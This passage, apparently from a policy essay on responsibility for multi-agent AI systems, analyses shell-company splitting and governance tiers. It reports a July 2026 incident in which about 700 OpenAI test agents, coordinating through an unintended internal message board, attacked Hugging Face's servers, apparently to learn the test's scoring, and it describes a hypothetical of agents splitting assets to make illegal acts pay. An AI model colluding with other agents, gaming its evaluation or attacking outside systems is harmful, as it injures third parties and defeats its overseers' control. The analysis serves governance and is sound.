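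Suppose a group of AI agents shares one goal and controls $100,000. It is considering an illegal act that would bring in $5,000 but carries a 10% chance of a judgment large enough to take everything the responsible company owns.

| | One company | Ten companies with $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the act | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Assets at risk | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected loss | $10,000 | $1,000 |
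| Does the act pay? | No | Yes |

The ten companies, like the twins, are satisfied if any one of them succeeds. The law would treat them as ten agents, but a penalty deters them only if it applies to all ten.

Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding new companies to discourage such splitting. In this example, it would do so only if nine extra companies cost the group more than the $4,000 it expects to gain, and the group could reuse those companies for other acts. If one person owned all ten companies, a court could use a registry to see the connection. But copies of one model may work for thousands of owners, and the registry would not reveal that the copies shared a goal.

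The A-corp is therefore a much more convincing solution to thin identity than to thick identity. To test the claim about thick identity, researchers could give AI agents known goals, let them run companies and share keys, and see whether the surviving companies contain fewer conflicts than the failed ones. They would also have to check whether agents with the same goal ended up in the same company.

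### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) discusses the incident using a study by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, which METR published in August. OpenAI intended the agents to work independently, but they found an internal service they could use as a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

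The agents developed rules for working together. They used labels such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, claimed ownership of shared resources and handed tasks to one another. Some risked ending their own runs to get information for others. One agent promised to take this risk and wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." It then asked for a delay, and another agent reminded it of its commitment.

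This looks like the case of the twins who do not mind which of them succeeds, but the evidence is mixed. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left, which had less to lose, and pressured them. Some agents refused to follow the group's rules. Grinbaum also warns that an agent's written reasoning may not show what caused its behaviour. METR found that the main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the test's scoring worked. Many agents could have had that goal separately because they were in the same kind of test.

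Investigators might have trouble naming a leader. One prominent coordinator assigned many tasks, but it often asked others to delegate too, and it was not the main coordinator of the attack. Coordination also continued after individual coordinators were gone.

### Four boundaries around one attack

The incident has at least four plausible boundaries. The last column shows who would be answerable in practice under each one, which may not be who would be liable in court.

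| Boundary | What it explains | What it leaves out | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent | Why one agent accepted or refused a task | Where the tasks and shared rules came from | Nobody directly; the agent has no assets and its run soon ends |
| The roughly 700 participants | Who carried out the attack | Help from agents that did not join | The participants, but only after the event |
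| All of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board | How rules, roles and information spread | Why some joined and others did not | A group with no way to answer as a group |
| OpenAI's whole deployment | Why the agents could reach one another and an outside company | How the agents came to cooperate | OpenAI |

Drawing the boundary around each agent preserves real differences, such as the one between an agent that refused to take part and one that recruited others. But Grinbaum argues that an explanation based on one agent is always incomplete here, because its reasons included promises and assignments from the others. Deleting one agent would also have achieved little, since others could continue its work.

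The boundary around the 700 participants is closest to how people describe a crime. But it excludes about 500 agents, some of which may have supplied information or helped set the rules that the attackers used. It also can't help prevent an attack, because nobody could have listed the participants before the attack began.

The boundary around everyone on the message board best explains the coordination. Grinbaum calls the resulting entity "the Board" and distinguishes it from the service on which the agents exchanged messages. The Board persisted while individual agents came and went, and agents treated its instructions as reasons to act. But he does not go as far as calling it a corporate agent, because it lacked a unified procedure for making decisions, which many theories of group agency require, and had no stable membership or way for anyone to hold it responsible.

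Penalizing everyone on the board would also punish the 500 or so agents that did not join the attack, about 42% of the total. This could even be counterproductive, because if agents expected the same penalty whether or not they took part, the penalty would give them no reason to refuse.

Placing the boundary around OpenAI's whole deployment adds the test environment, the company's safeguards and the people who ran it. This boundary helps least in explaining how the cooperation developed, but it identifies an organisation that can pay compensation, preserve records and change the tests. Grinbaum's view supports separating the explanation of the cooperation from the assignment of responsibility. He argues that a system does not become responsible just by becoming complex enough, because responsibility belongs to human practices of settling conflicts and passing judgement.

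The incident is therefore an easy case for thin identity, because one company ran all the agents. A-corps would have added little. If OpenAI had placed every agent in one A-corp, OpenAI would still have owned it. If it had given each agent its own A-corp, there would have been about 1,200 companies, none of which matched the group that formed on the message board. Tokens would have recorded what the agents had permission to do, but the group formed through a channel that nobody had meant them to use.

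The size of the records is another difficulty. The investigators had about 1,300 long transcripts as well as the messages, so they used AI systems for much of the analysis. According to Grinbaum, those systems were sometimes too sympathetic to the agents they studied. Anyone using such an analysis to decide which agents took part should have people check a sample of the original records.

### Links between organisations

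Legal responsibility is harder to assign when different organisations run the agents. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act does not deal with this clearly. The act assigns duties to a *provider*, which develops an AI system, and a *deployer*, which uses it. In the paper's example, a deployer takes a freely available language model, adds software that lets it act repeatedly, and connects it to a live database. According to the paper, the act has no clear rule about who is liable for what the combined system does.

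This example may be easier than they suggest, because the deployer chose both the added software and the access to the database. The home-network story is harder because Claude, GPT-7, Qwen, Alexa and MeshBoost each contributed something, and no company designed the combination.

The Gradient Institute's report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), groups deployments into three tiers by how much governance the interacting agents share. The table adds an example with the two houses, which assumes that an AI agent runs on each hub.

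| Tier | Common governance | Example with the two houses | Who can correct a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | One energy company runs both hubs' agents | That company |
| Federated | Several organisations follow agreed rules | Two companies run one agent each in the supplier's scheme | Each company for its own agent; all of them together for the rules |
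| Open | No central authority | Hub A's agent buys electricity from unknown agents online | Nobody for the whole system; some problems need public infrastructure or collective action |

The classification depends on the *minimum* common governance that an organisation can assume. Suppose one energy company runs both hubs' agents and then lets hub A's agent trade with strangers online. The company still controls both hubs, but the deployment as a whole now belongs in the open tier. The company can change or disconnect its own agents, but it can't inspect or correct the strangers' agents.

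This gives an analyst a useful boundary that marks how far one organisation can act alone, whether or not the group is an agent. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to find that limit before they deploy a system, and to decide whether their available controls are good enough. For risks that no existing organisation can control, they describe the gap for policymakers but do not recommend particular laws.

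The framework has a narrower scope than the two-house example. It covers agents built on language models that plan, act and observe the results in a loop, which excludes an ordinary thermostat. It also assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents. If the residents of both houses set up their own AI agents and let them trade electricity directly, the framework would not cover that link.

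The Hugging Face incident also shows that an organisation can have control of its agents without overseeing them. The links among the agents were all inside OpenAI, which puts them in the singular tier, where an organisation should have the most control. Yet the agents formed a group that OpenAI had not planned, and the attack harmed another company that had no part in governing them. An organisation that uses the tiers should therefore classify what its agents could affect as well as which agents they are meant to work with.

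In the federated and open tiers, it also matters who keeps the records. Boer and Sileno point out that the design of a distributed system determines who has which duties and who has to prove what. In the home-network story, the resident has to ask Claude to investigate a problem that Claude may have caused, and each company's agents report that they followed the rules. Two companies that run the hubs in houses A and B could avoid this by agreeing in advance to each log every request between the hubs and give the logs to an independent party. If the shared cable then overloaded, the residents could find out which hub had started which heat pump.
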